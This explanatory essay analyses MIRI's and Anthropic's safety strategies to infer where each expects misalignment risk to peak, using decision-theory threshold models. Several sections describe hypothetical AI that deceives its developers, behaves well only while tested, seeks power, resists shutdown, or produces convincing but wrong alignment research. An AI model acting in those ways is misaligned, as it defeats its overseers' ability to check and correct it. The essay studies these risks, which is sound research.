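# What AI safety organizations' strategies reveal about when they expect misalignment risk to peak

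## How a safety strategy can be read as a bet

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. People who work on misalignment disagree about how capable AI will be when the danger is greatest. Some expect the danger to peak when AI can first transform research and the economy, while others expect it to peak later, when AI systems far exceed human ability.

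The disagreement affects what people work on. Someone worried about the next few generations of AI will build safeguards for them, while someone worried about the much stronger systems that come later will look for methods that still work on those, or will try to stop anyone from building them. A safety plan is therefore partly a bet on which systems will be most dangerous, and an observer can try to infer that belief from the plan.

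Four organizations placed bets of this kind between 2013 and 2026. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit that spent years on the theory of alignment and now urges governments to halt AI development, in *The Problem* (2025) and elsewhere. Anthropic develops the Claude models, and its founders wanted a laboratory that does safety research on the most advanced systems. OpenAI develops ChatGPT and the GPT models, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, develops the Gemini models. None of the four appears to have published a probability for where the danger peaks, so any claim about their beliefs on this point is an inference.

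### Early and late danger

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a plan by Google DeepMind researchers, distinguishes misalignment from other ways AI can cause harm, including misuse, where a user asks the system for something harmful, and mistakes. An AI agent running a power grid makes a mistake if it overloads a line without knowing that the line needs maintenance. A system that gives its overseers a convincing answer despite having learned that the answer is wrong is misaligned.

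Early transformative AI means the first systems able to do most research and economic work at roughly the level of top human experts. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith limits this to fields that allow such superiority, which excludes tic-tac-toe, for example. The catastrophe at issue is what he calls loss of control, in which AI systems seek power in ways that neither users nor designers intended, people fail to correct them, and the systems become the dominant actors on the planet, with humans sidelined or dead.

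The risk peak is the capability level, not the date, at which most of the probability of such a catastrophe lies. The calendar time between two capability levels could be short. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance that less than one year will separate AI able to handle nine in ten knowledge-work jobs from AI that clearly outthinks the greatest human minds in nine out of ten fields. He gives a 50% chance that the gap will be less than four years and a 75% chance that it will be less than ten.

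The case for an early peak rests on the conditions in which the first transformative systems would arrive. Companies and governments would be in a hurry to use them. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) warns of competitive races in which corporations or nations deploy AI that nobody has good reason to trust. Safeguards would be immature, since nobody would have had such systems to practise on. In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy who has since joined Anthropic, imagines a world that has prepared little and whose developers need only some level of safety before they can sell. Wide deployment would also give AI systems power. As Carlsmith points out, they can sabotage a laboratory's computer security more easily if they already do most of the security work. So a system no cleverer than a good human expert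 might still be very dangerous because of its many copies and the jobs people have given it.

Risk can peak early only if it falls afterwards, and Karnofsky gives a reason it might. In *Success without dignity* (2023), he divides the task into first reaching powerful, roughly human-level AI that is safe, and then preventing anyone from deploying something irrecoverably dangerous. Once safe human-level systems exist in large numbers, they can do alignment research, look for security holes and help enforce standards. The second stage still includes keeping AI aligned beyond human level, but people would have these systems' help.

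Oversight is the heart of the case for a late peak. A chess grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad move, Anthropic observes, but a novice cannot spot a grandmaster's. Shah and colleagues likewise expect supervision to get harder as the gap between the system and its overseer widens. Karnofsky, in *Success without dignity*, names some of the checks that would weaken. Human judges would find it harder to settle a debate between two very advanced AI systems, testers would find it harder to stage a test that the system does not recognize as one, and a developer who trains a system on its own internal states might teach it to disguise them. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, supplies the motive. Power is useful for most objectives, so an agent with flawed objectives would plausibly have reason to seek power over people, and he describes building agents much more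 intelligent than ourselves as "playing with fire". A mistake at this stage also allows no second try, because nobody can retrain a system that has already taken control. (MIRI goes further and expects a break between weaker and stronger systems, so that methods which work on the former fail on the latter.)

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues for the late peak in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025). He accepts 2% to 20% as a sensible range for the chance that early transformative AI deliberately schemes against its developers and succeeds, but he thinks most of the probability of catastrophe comes from stronger systems. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on containing untrustworthy AI, replied that stopping early systems from subverting their developers is robustly good and deserves a substantial share of safety effort. He said he would not want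 that share to fall below 20%, and conceded that he had never justified a number for the problem's importance in detail. About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that they had found the crux of their disagreement, which is how likely early systems are to scheme and how easily developers could fix it, and that neither of them had fully argued it.

Nobody has observed either catastrophe, and both sides argue from mechanisms they have not measured. Shlegeris's position does not commit him to an early peak in risk, because someone can want a fifth of all safety effort to go to early systems and still think most of the danger comes later.

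### The point of no return

A catastrophe can become unavoidable long before it happens. In *The date of AI Takeover*, Kokotajlo calls this moment the point of no return, the day when people who want to reduce AI risk can no longer reduce it by much. In one of his examples, a superhuman AI is still locked in its developer's laboratory, but nobody knows how to align it, and rivals who will not listen to warnings are about to build their own. The outcome is already settled, though the takeover may be years away. In another, fairly weak AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that slowing down has become politically impossible. In a third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has damaged public debate so badly that no government will take the risk seriously.

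Kokotajlo concedes that influence may decline over years rather than disappear in a day. In a companion essay, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, he argues that the point of no return is reasonably likely to come before world economic growth visibly speeds up. That would put it before most of the effects people associate with transformative AI.

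Wentworth's account of how the world ends follows the same pattern. A laboratory builds early transformative AI and uses it to research how to align superintelligence. The AI produces research that looks fine but is wrong, which he calls "slop". The researchers cannot tell, partly because testing the method on a superintelligence would risk everyone's life. They conclude that they have solved the problem and build the superintelligence, which kills people. The risk peak is therefore late by the definition above, but the fatal error happens at the early stage and involves no scheming.

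Carlsmith describes the opposite mismatch, in which a developer might build a superintelligence that is safe to use but do so too late, because a rogue system is already loose or more reckless rivals hold most of the power.

An organization that studies early transformative AI may fear a catastrophe caused by those systems, or it may fear that people will use them badly when preparing for the next ones. To tell which, an observer has to ask what the work would prevent as well as which systems it studies.

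### From choices to beliefs

Decision theorists have studied how to infer people's beliefs from their actions for a century. In *Truth and probability*, written in 1926, the philosopher Frank Ramsey (1931) argued that the odds at which a person accepts a bet measure how strongly that person believes something. If someone will pay up to £20 for a ticket that pays £100 if it rains tomorrow, that person believes to a degree of 20% that it will rain. Patrick Suppes stresses in *Ramsey's psychological theory of belief* that Ramsey wanted a way to measure belief itself, because it is no use telling people to match their beliefs to the probabilities if nobody can say how strong a belief is.

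The ticket measures the buyer's degree of belief only if a pound is worth the same to them in rain and in sunshine, and if £100 is worth exactly five times as much as £20. Ramsey's method, which Richard Bradley lays out in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, avoids these assumptions. The observer begins with a proposition that the person thinks is as likely as not and whose truth makes no difference to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey*, the person's degree of belief is one half if they don't care whether they get the better of two prizes when the proposition is true and the worse when it is false, or the other way round. Gambles on that proposition then give a scale for how much the person values other things, and the observer can use the scale to work out all their other degrees of belief. If the person is indifferent between a sure thing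 of value V and a gamble that yields B if it rains and W if it does not, their degree of belief in rain is (V − W)/(B − W).

The statistician Leonard Savage turned this approach into a general theory of choice in the 1950s. On his account, a rational person weights the value of each of an action's possible outcomes by the probability of the circumstances that lead to it, and takes the action with the highest total. Explaining an action in this theory therefore requires both what the person wants and what they believe. Dietrich and List give the example of Franz, who leaves his office for Starbucks because he wants a coffee and believes Starbucks has coffee and his office does not.

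Economists have used people's choices to infer what they want. Paul Samuelson introduced the term "revealed preference" in 1938. His goal, according to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, was to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left that consumer better off. Revealed belief relies on the same kind of inference, but the observer assumes that an organization's values are known and infers its beliefs from what it does.

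A single choice fits many combinations of beliefs and values. Suppose a woman thinks getting soaked is ten times as bad as carrying an umbrella. She should take the umbrella whenever she thinks the chance of rain is above 10%. If she thinks getting soaked is only twice as bad, she should take it only when she thinks the chance is above 50%. A neighbour who sees her leave with the umbrella can't tell whether she expects rain or has a strong reason to stay dry, such as an expensive coat.

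Philosophers of economics are familiar with this difficulty. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, lists an "argument from belief" as one of the two most common objections to the theory. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, argued that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference, and that it is a mistake to require them to avoid all reference to unobservable mental states. A reply to him, *A Critique of Hausman’s Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory*, argues that even belief and preference together are not enough, and that efficacy is also needed.

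Efficacy is the most troublesome of these when interpreting safety organizations' strategies. The organizations presumably all want to avoid either kind of catastrophe, so their values may differ only modestly. But an organization can choose not to work on superintelligence because it thinks the risk is small, or because it thinks nothing it could do now would help.

### A threshold for early work

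A simple model shows how much this matters. Let p be the share of the total risk that is early. Someone who puts the chance of an early catastrophe at 10% and of a late one at 30% has a p of 25%. Someone who agrees on the 10% but puts the late chance at 1% has a p of about 91%, even though they see less risk overall. So p describes when the risk falls, not how large it is. Let a be the tractability of early risk, meaning the fraction of it that one unit of early-focused work removes, and let b be the tractability of late risk, meaning the fraction of it that one unit of late-focused work removes.

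A unit of early work removes p·a of the total risk, and a unit of late work removes (1 − p)·b. Early work is the better choice when

p·a > (1 − p)·b

which rearranges to

p > b/(a + b).

If a is 4% and b is 1%, the threshold is 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. An organization that then chooses early work reveals only that it puts p above 20%. It may well think that three quarters of the danger comes from superintelligence. If the two values are swapped, the threshold is 80%.

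| Early work removes (a) | Late work removes (b) | Early work is better if p exceeds | Choice at p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1% | 20% | Early |
| 2% | 1% | 33% | Early |
| 1% | 1% | 50% | Either |
| 1% | 4% | 80% | Late |

Two organizations that both put p at 50% will therefore make opposite choices if they disagree about what research can achieve. If a is no larger than b, an organization's choice of early work shows that it places most of the risk early, but if a is larger, the choice doesn't show this. Values also affect the choice, since an organization that considers an early catastrophe twice as bad as a late one will act as if a were twice as large.

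Tractability also changes over time. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee, says that safety work used to be mostly theorizing and persuasion but now includes many concrete projects with clear goals. If he is right, early work has probably become more tractable, and organizations would move toward it even if they hadn't changed their minds about when the risk will peak.

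A halt, meaning an enforced international stop to progress toward smarter-than-human AI, does not fit on either side of the inequality because, if it comes in time, it cuts both early and late risk. If a unit of effort toward a halt removes a fraction c of both, the total reduction is p·c + (1 − p)·c, which equals c for any p. The halt is the best choice when c exceeds both p·a and (1 − p)·b. Suppose again that a is 4% and b is 1%. If c is 5%, the halt is best at every value of p, so campaigning for it reveals nothing about when an organization expects risk to peak. If c is 2%, the halt is best only when p is below 50%, so the choice reveals a little about the expected peak. Campaigning for a halt mainly reveals that an organization expects less from research than from politics.

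The model treats early and late risk as fully separate, but a world that avoids an early catastrophe still faces the late danger. If q is the chance of a late catastrophe once the world has survived the early stage, early work removes only p·a·(1 − q) of the total risk. With a at 4% and b at 1%, the threshold rises from 20% to 33% when q is 50%, and to 71% when q is 90%. Someone who thinks superintelligence is almost certainly fatal therefore has little reason to work on reducing early risk, even if the early stage is dangerous too.

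An opposite and possibly larger correction is that early work can also reduce late risk, if it produces AI systems that people can trust to help align their successors. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot", a range of capability in which AI is good enough to improve safety radically but not yet able to disempower humanity, given the precautions around it. He is unsure whether the world will get such a period, or how long it would last. Suppose that a unit of early work removes a fraction s of late risk in addition to its effect on early risk. If s is greater than b, early work is the better choice at any value of p, including zero. An organization that believed that all the danger came from superintelligence could then spend its whole budget on early transformative AI without contradicting itself.

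### Statements, budgets and changes of course

Three kinds of evidence bear on what an organization believes. Public statements are the weakest guide to p, because they are easy to make and customers, regulators and possible recruits all read them. They are a better guide to a and b. Anthropic, for instance, wants its research to improve matters most in the scenarios where safety research is most likely to have an outsized effect. Shah and colleagues prioritize risks whose underlying capabilities they can foresee, and leave the novel risks of superintelligence to future work. In both cases the stated reason for the choice is what research can accomplish, so reading the choice as a forecast of the peak would ignore that explanation.

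The allocation of staff and compute is better evidence because it requires giving something up. A company cannot sell the computing power it has given to a safety team, for example. But a budget at one moment shows only which side of a threshold an organization is on, and the observer has to guess where that threshold is. Organizations also spend money on what they are good at and what brings in money, regardless of what they believe about risk.

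The response to new facts is the strongest evidence of the three. An organization that changes course keeps most of its people, values and sources of income, so comparing its choices before and after holds much else fixed. Suppose an organization does early work with a at 4% and b at 1%, then learns that its methods work half as well as it thought, so a falls to 2%. Its threshold rises from 20% to 33%. If it carries on, it reveals a p above 33%. If it switches to late work, it reveals a p between 20% and 33%, which is far more than any single budget could show. Such changes should be fairly common. Anthropic describes its own research plans as "short-term bets" that it is prepared to alter as it learns.

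Unlike in this example, a new fact usually changes more than one number. If a current AI system fails badly in public, its developer may conclude both that early danger is greater and that its safeguards are worse than it had assumed. The first conclusion raises p and the second lowers a, and these changes push the developer in opposite directions.

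## MIRI's theoretical research for superintelligence, 2013 to 2022

In December 2014 MIRI published its first technical research agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein. They wanted to know how to design an AI system that is far more capable than people and reliably does what people intend. MIRI later renamed the agenda *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* and explained its approach. Because people knew little about how such systems would work, MIRI had chosen to develop the basic concepts and theory it thought most likely to help future engineers.

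Agent foundations is the theory of idealized reasoners that choose actions in pursuit of a goal. The agenda covered how such an agent should model a world it is part of, how it should make decisions, how it can be uncertain about mathematical facts it has not had time to work out, and how it can reason about agents smarter than itself. It also included designs that tolerate their builders' mistakes and ways for a system to learn what people value.

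Someone who expects the risk to peak late has a reason to prefer theory, because a test on a superintelligence could be fatal and a test on a weaker system might miss the problem. MIRI (2015) illustrated this with a search algorithm that designed a circuit and made use of circuit tracks' ability to carry radio signals. Had the researchers tested the algorithm on a simulated board that left out this effect, they would have noticed nothing wrong. MIRI expected larger surprises from smarter-than-human systems and concluded that testing is "essential, but not sufficient".

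### How an agent can trust a smarter successor

Suppose agent A acts only after proving that an action is safe, and it is considering whether to build a smarter agent, B, that follows the same rule. A cannot check B's actions one by one in advance, because if it could predict them all, B would not be smarter. A must instead argue in general that whatever B does is safe, because B acts only after proving that an action is safe and whatever B proves is true.

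The problem is the claim that whatever B proves is true. If A and B use the same axioms, A has to prove that its own proofs can be trusted, and a theorem the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 shows why it can't. If a system of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can already prove P. Suppose P is "it is safe to burn down the laboratory". If A could prove that any proof of P can be trusted, it could also prove P, and would then be allowed to burn down the laboratory. The same is true for any other P, so an agent that could prove all its own proofs trustworthy could prove any statement, true or false.

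A can get round this by giving B weaker axioms than its own, since a stronger system can prove a weaker one sound. But B must then give its successor weaker axioms still, so each generation can prove less than the one before. MIRI wanted a design that an agent could pass on indefinitely, like a repeating tile. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) describes this problem, which it calls the Löbian obstacle. Paul Christiano, who would later dispute MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky's view of the danger, helped refine the work at a workshop in 2012.

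Progress was slow. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs. Armstrong offered no positive results for such agents, and Demski and colleagues were still sketching basic ones in 2025.

MIRI's choice to work on a problem about endless chains of successors is some evidence that it expected risk to peak late, since the problem matters most to people who think the danger lies far along the chain. The evidence is not conclusive, because Soares and Fallenstein also recommended their topics as tractable and uncrowded.

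### An alternative to gradient descent

MIRI moved gradually from pure theory toward software. In *New paper* (2016), it announced that it planned to spend about half its research time on a second agenda, about machine learning. In 2017 it began projects that relied far more on programming. *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) describes their aims.

Most modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts a system's internal numbers to reduce its errors. It produces capable systems whose inner workings nobody designed. MIRI looked for a different foundation that would apply as broadly but let people understand and direct the result from the start. It also ran experiments on alignment problems deeper than any researchers had yet put into software. Much of the code was in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic. The earlier theory had needed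 a rare kind of mathematician, but Soares thought good engineers from many backgrounds could speed up the new work.

The purpose of the new algorithms was what he called deconfusion, or becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. He did not expect them to do practical tasks, such as sorting pictures of cats, any time soon. He used infinity as an example of deconfusion. At ten, he could not say what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation, and neither could the best mathematicians of 1700. By twenty he could, because later mathematicians had made the concept precise. He thought people's ideas about "aiming" a powerful optimizer were still as confused as those early ideas about infinity.

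Soares also explained why MIRI did not try to make existing systems more robust. He wrote that even if that work went very well, an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can reason across most fields as people do, would still be too opaque to align if it were built on similar principles. In terms of the previous section's model, his claim was that s, the fraction of late risk that a unit of early work removes, is close to zero.

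MIRI kept most of this research secret, partly because it could not tell whether its insights would also make AI more capable. Soares contrasted interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic tells a programmer how large a calculation's error could be but does not make the calculation faster, so a similar insight would be safe to publish. Probability theory helped people invent machine learning, so a similar insight might not be. Because of the secrecy, outsiders trying to learn why the programme failed have little besides MIRI's own account.

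### The admission of December 2020

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. They stopped partly because he thought AGI might arrive before such slow work could produce results. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project and others looked for something new. MIRI did not make the decision for lack of money. It expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million that year, and donors had given so much that it skipped its winter fundraiser.

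After the failure, MIRI's leaders were still pessimistic about most other proposals, and they said their next work was unlikely to resemble the directions popular elsewhere.

This reaction is more revealing than the original choice of research, because when an organization loses faith in late work, b falls, and so does the value of p above which early work is the better choice. Suppose, for illustration, that MIRI had put a at 1% and b at 4%. It would then have preferred late work at any p below 80%. If b fell to 0.5%, that threshold would fall to 33%. An organization that still refused early work would either have a p below 33% or think early work removed much less than 1% of early risk. MIRI's low opinion of other approaches makes the second explanation quite possible, so its refusal does not settle p. But in all its statements before and after the failure, MIRI placed the danger in systems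 that outthink people. The most natural inference is that it lost confidence in its method without changing its mind about where the danger lies.

MIRI considered housing several unrelated lines of research, committing to one new approach after a period of exploration, or salvaging ideas from the failed project. Smaller theoretical projects continued, including Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, a framework for reasoning when the truth may not be among the hypotheses a reasoner can consider. Over the next two years, MIRI seems to have announced nothing on the scale of the 2017 programme. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee called the research push "absolutely the right bet" but said it had produced essentially nothing.

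### Why lessons from weaker systems might not carry over

MIRI's leaders gave their fullest account of the danger after their own method had failed. In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. Christiano, who by then ran the Alignment Research Center, replied that month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). He agreed that AI might abruptly and permanently disempower humanity, but thought Yudkowsky far too confident. In a comment he put the risk closer to 20% than to 99.99%. Soares's *A central AI alignment problem*, published a few days before Christiano's reply, focuses on one of Yudkowsky's premises.

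Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger comes from having no second try once a misaligned system is capable enough to kill everyone. Christiano accepts this but objects to the inference that researchers can learn nothing before that point. They can already, for example, build toy models of alignment failures and work on methods for inspecting the inside of an AI system. He worries that companies can sell useful AI without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it in time. Yudkowsky grants that people can learn a good deal from weaker systems, so their disagreement is over how much of it will still be true of stronger ones.

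One reason for doubt is that some problems may not appear until late. Yudkowsky's example is a system that behaves well in order to deceive its programmers. If only about half of superintelligence's alignment problems appear before that one, the rest will appear when the system is already hiding things. Researchers could try to provoke the later problems early, but they would have to foresee them, reproduce them in the right form and find solutions that still worked on a much more capable system. Christiano replies that researchers can study deception in advance. He argues that if they fail to solve it, everyone dies whatever the other problems are, and if they succeed, they can go on to study the rest. His argument depends on researchers having time between one problem and the next.

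Yudkowsky thinks capabilities will probably rise fast and break many safeguards at once, leaving little time to respond. He cites human evolution as evidence. Natural selection shaped people to have descendants, but they invented contraception once they became capable enough, and most of this divergence came late and quickly. Christiano thinks natural selection is a weak analogy for training an AI system, because developers can shape training deliberately, and he prefers to compare it to animal breeding. If people were bred to be friendly, he thinks they would probably stay friendly across today's range of human ability, though the method might fail far beyond it. He also expects developers to keep training their systems as intelligence gradually rises, so alignment would not have to hold through one large jump in capability. Google DeepMind's 2025 plan similarly assumes that progress will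 be continuous.

Soares had already responded to the case for gradual progress in his essay. He argued that humans, the one known example of evolved general intelligence, broke sharply with earlier trends, since their machines fly faster and higher than any animal and carry more. He then declined to argue further, saying that people who do not believe in the hard problem will certainly not solve it. One historical example is weak evidence for so much confidence, although Christiano has no example of a superintelligence arriving gradually either. If Soares is right, the first transformative systems might exist so briefly that little of the risk could come from them.

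Soares's central premise is that capabilities generalize further than alignment does, where generalizing means continuing to work in situations unlike those in training. He imagines a company called OpenMind that trains its AI in many games and simulations. The AI follows instructions, lets designated characters shut it down and gives good answers to moral questions, so the company concludes that alignment is easy. Then the AI takes what Soares calls a "sharp left turn" and becomes good at things far outside its training, such as biotechnology. It still reasons well in the new situation but is no longer willing to be shut down.

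Soares expects this because an AI can learn the same lessons about accurate thinking from many different tasks, much as a person can learn the same arithmetic by counting apples or coins. Yudkowsky adds that false beliefs get corrected because predictions based on them fail. Nothing similar corrects a goal that fits every training example but leads to terrible outcomes in new circumstances. Christiano agrees that an AI will learn an accurate picture of the world more reliably than a general habit of being nice, but he calls Yudkowsky's reasoning about generalization too sloppy to support a conclusion several steps away. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review, also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities, and traces part of the dispute to different assumptions about how much the AI acts on its own and how closely people supervise it.

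The two sides also disagree about whether weaker AI can help people survive stronger AI. Yudkowsky argues that an aligned system is of little use unless it can stop everyone else from building an unaligned one. His deliberately exaggerated example is a system that destroys all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He thinks that any system powerful enough to do this would itself be dangerous, and that people could not check its plans. Christiano answers that no single act needs to save the world. He argues that AI systems can speed up alignment research before they become catastrophically dangerous, and that in nearly every field checking a solution is much easier than finding one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind later made plans that rely on something like Christiano's answer.

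MIRI's failures contributed to Yudkowsky's pessimism. He cites its failure to find a formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but would not try to cause the shutdown. Christiano replies that society has spent very little effort on alignment, and that a small institute's failure is weak evidence that a problem can't be solved. This objection also applies to the failure of the 2017 programme. It is a reason to doubt MIRI's estimate of b, but it has no bearing on p.

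Soares stated in advance what might change his mind. A better theoretical understanding of intelligence might persuade him, as might AI systems passing certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, though he could not say exactly which thresholds. He would not take a language model's good answers to moral questions as much evidence either way. Good behaviour from the next few generations of AI would therefore do little to change his view of the danger, and MIRI would be more likely to change its strategy because of a new view of what could be done about it. In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that restraint by the leading developers would only gain time unless progress in both computer hardware and software stopped completely worldwide, and by 2024 MIRI was campaigning for a halt.

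## Anthropic spreads its research over three scenarios, 2023

In March 2023, nine months after Yudkowsky published his reasons for expecting AGI to kill everyone, Anthropic set out its own strategy in *Core views on AI safety*. MIRI's leaders were sure that alignment is extremely hard, but Anthropic thought nobody could know yet. Its researchers found it difficult to predict how even the next few AI systems would behave, so they planned for everything from alignment being very easy to it being impossible.

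Anthropic also disagreed with MIRI about method. It argued that there are too many possible AI systems, and too many ways for them to go wrong, to explore "from the armchair alone". It warned that theorists might concentrate on problems that never arise and miss large ones that do. Anthropic did not consider the systems of 2023 an imminent danger. But it expected developers to train their largest models with about a thousand times more computing power within five years, and it put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10%.

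### Easy, hard or impossible

In Anthropic's optimistic scenario, advanced AI is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through a safety failure, because the techniques available in 2023 are already largely good enough. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers like the ones they prefer. Another is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and revises answers according to a written list of principles, which reduces the need for human feedback. The main dangers would be misuse, widespread automation and shifts in power between countries.

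In the intermediate scenario, a catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, people cannot control a system broadly more capable than they are, so they should not build one. Anthropic also mentioned a "near-pessimistic" scenario, in which the world might have to halt AI progress while researchers work on safety.

Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who studies how AI models work internally, explained in an online comment which research served which scenario. The last column of this table draws on both his comment and the essay.

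| Scenario | Anthropic's role | Research that serves it |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Speed up beneficial uses of AI, reduce near-term harms and perhaps advise policymakers on wider effects | RLHF, Constitutional AI, studies of AI's effects on society |
| Intermediate | Identify the dangers, find safe ways to train powerful systems and get others to adopt them | Scalable oversight, process-oriented learning, and interpretability if alignment is fairly hard |
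| Pessimistic | Show that safety techniques cannot prevent a catastrophe, and sound the alarm | Interpretability, tests for dangerous behaviour, research on generalization |

Scalable oversight means using AI to help people judge AI work they could not judge unaided. Process-oriented learning rewards a system for following steps that people understand and approve of, whether or not it gets the right result. To test for dangerous behaviour, Anthropic planned to train traits such as deception into small models too weak to do harm, and study them there. In its research on generalization, Anthropic tried to trace a model's behaviour back to the training data, for example to learn whether a model that talks about deceiving people is only repeating text it has seen.

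Anthropic also divided its research by purpose. Capabilities research makes AI better at tasks in general and gives safety researchers models to study, and Anthropic mostly kept it unpublished. Alignment capabilities research develops training methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless. Alignment science checks whether those methods work and whether they would hold up on more capable systems. Anthropic compared the last two to a blue team that builds defences and a red team that looks for holes in them. If alignment was easy, the training methods might be Anthropic's most useful work. The harder alignment was, the more Anthropic would rely on alignment science, and if alignment was nearly impossible, Anthropic would need alignment science to make the case for halting AI development.

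### What difficulty implies about timing

The three scenarios describe how hard alignment is, not how capable AI will be when the risk peaks, so someone who thinks alignment is hard could expect either an early or a late peak. The risk could peak early if today's methods fail on the first systems able to do an expert's work and companies deploy those systems anyway. It would peak late if the methods work on those systems and fail only on ones that nobody can supervise. In either case, the world is in the intermediate scenario if researchers can repair the failure and in the pessimistic scenario if they can't.

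The two questions are connected, however, by Anthropic's warning that the most pessimistic scenarios might look optimistic until someone creates very powerful AI. If alignment is impossible in this way, RLHF will seem to work at first, models will behave well and companies will sell them without serious trouble. The risk can't peak during those years, because the fatal problem will appear only in systems more powerful than any that have behaved well so far.

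It is unclear how much more powerful, because Anthropic did not define "very powerful". It wrote that some problems might appear only once AI can deceive people or devise strategies that people do not understand, which suggests a late peak. But it also wrote that many of its most serious concerns might arise only with "near-human-level systems", which would be roughly as capable as early transformative AI. The warning therefore rules out a peak among systems like those of 2023 but gives little information about p, the share of the risk that is early.

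Anthropic tied two lines of research to particular levels of capability. It thought process-oriented learning might be the most promising way to train safe systems "up to and somewhat beyond human-level capabilities", and that scalable oversight might be the best approach for systems that exceed human abilities. This suggests Anthropic took both early and late danger seriously in 2023, but it did not publish how many people or how much computing power it gave to each line of research.

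### Putting effort where research helps most

When Anthropic shared the essay on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers debate, a reader asked how likely it thought each scenario was. Olah did not want to give an official probability distribution. He said employees ranged from very pessimistic to optimistic, but their views averaged out to something close to "a uniform prior over possibilities", which treats the possibilities as about equally likely when there is almost no evidence to separate them. Olah thought many LessWrong readers considered the pessimistic scenario the most likely. He added that even a 33% chance of it would be "absolutely terrifying", and that nobody should create a potentially catastrophic system without very compelling evidence against that scenario.

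Anthropic put more effort into the intermediate scenarios, though, because it favoured those where research could have an outsized effect. In the pessimistic ones, it expected research to make little difference except by supporting warnings about the danger. Olah argued that relatively easy worlds offered an enormous opportunity for work that might, say, raise the chance of things going well from 20% to 30%.

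A hypothetical example shows how much the distribution of effort can differ from the distribution of risk under this rule. Suppose each scenario has a one-in-three chance of being true, and a research programme lowers the chance of catastrophe in each as follows.

| Scenario | Chance of catastrophe without the research | Chance with it | Reduction in overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 1% | 0.5% | 0.2 points |
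| Intermediate | 30% | 20% | 3.3 points |
| Pessimistic | 90% | 89% | 0.3 points |

The pessimistic scenario accounts for about 74% of the risk, but the intermediate one accounts for about 87% of the benefit. An organization with these beliefs would concentrate on the intermediate scenario. If all the danger in the pessimistic scenario came from superintelligence, the organization would make this choice even though it believed at least 74% of the total risk would come late.

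The alarm complicates the calculation, because evidence that leads to a halt would help most in the pessimistic scenario. In the example, if work on that evidence had a one-in-nine chance of bringing about a halt that prevented the catastrophe, it would do as much good as work on the intermediate scenario. An organization that follows Anthropic's rule therefore has to estimate both how hard alignment is and how likely governments are to listen. Anthropic's essay contained no such estimate.

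Olah also said that Anthropic's research was then "in some ways more invested in optimistic scenarios", partly because simple methods had to come first. He quoted a colleague's saying that they had first tried the dumbest way to solve alignment, which was prompting, and then the second dumbest, which was fine-tuning. Simple methods provide a foundation and a baseline for later ones. They are also necessary for studying the pessimistic scenario, since researchers can't investigate how a simple method fails until they have a model trained with it. Olah expected more projects for the pessimistic scenarios as work on the easier ones progressed. Judging Anthropic by its 2023 research alone would therefore have overstated the company's optimism.

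### When good behaviour proves nothing

Anthropic's work on oversight and process-oriented learning could produce a model that behaves well on every test, including "honeypots" that tempt it to misbehave by making misbehavior seem likely to go unnoticed. The model may behave well because it is aligned, in which case the world is probably in a very optimistic scenario. Or it may recognize the tests and behave well only until it is powerful enough not to, which would be one of the most pessimistic scenarios.

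More tests of the same kind would not help, and probability theory shows why. After a test, the odds that a model is aligned rather than deceptive are

odds before the test × (chance that an aligned model passes ÷ chance that a deceptive model passes).

If aligned and deceptive models are both almost certain to pass, the ratio of their pass rates is about 1, and a pass barely changes the odds that a model is aligned. To learn much from a pass, researchers need a check that a deceptive model would often fail. For example, if an aligned model always passed and a deceptive one passed 40% of the time, a pass would turn even odds into odds of 2.5 to 1 that the model was aligned.

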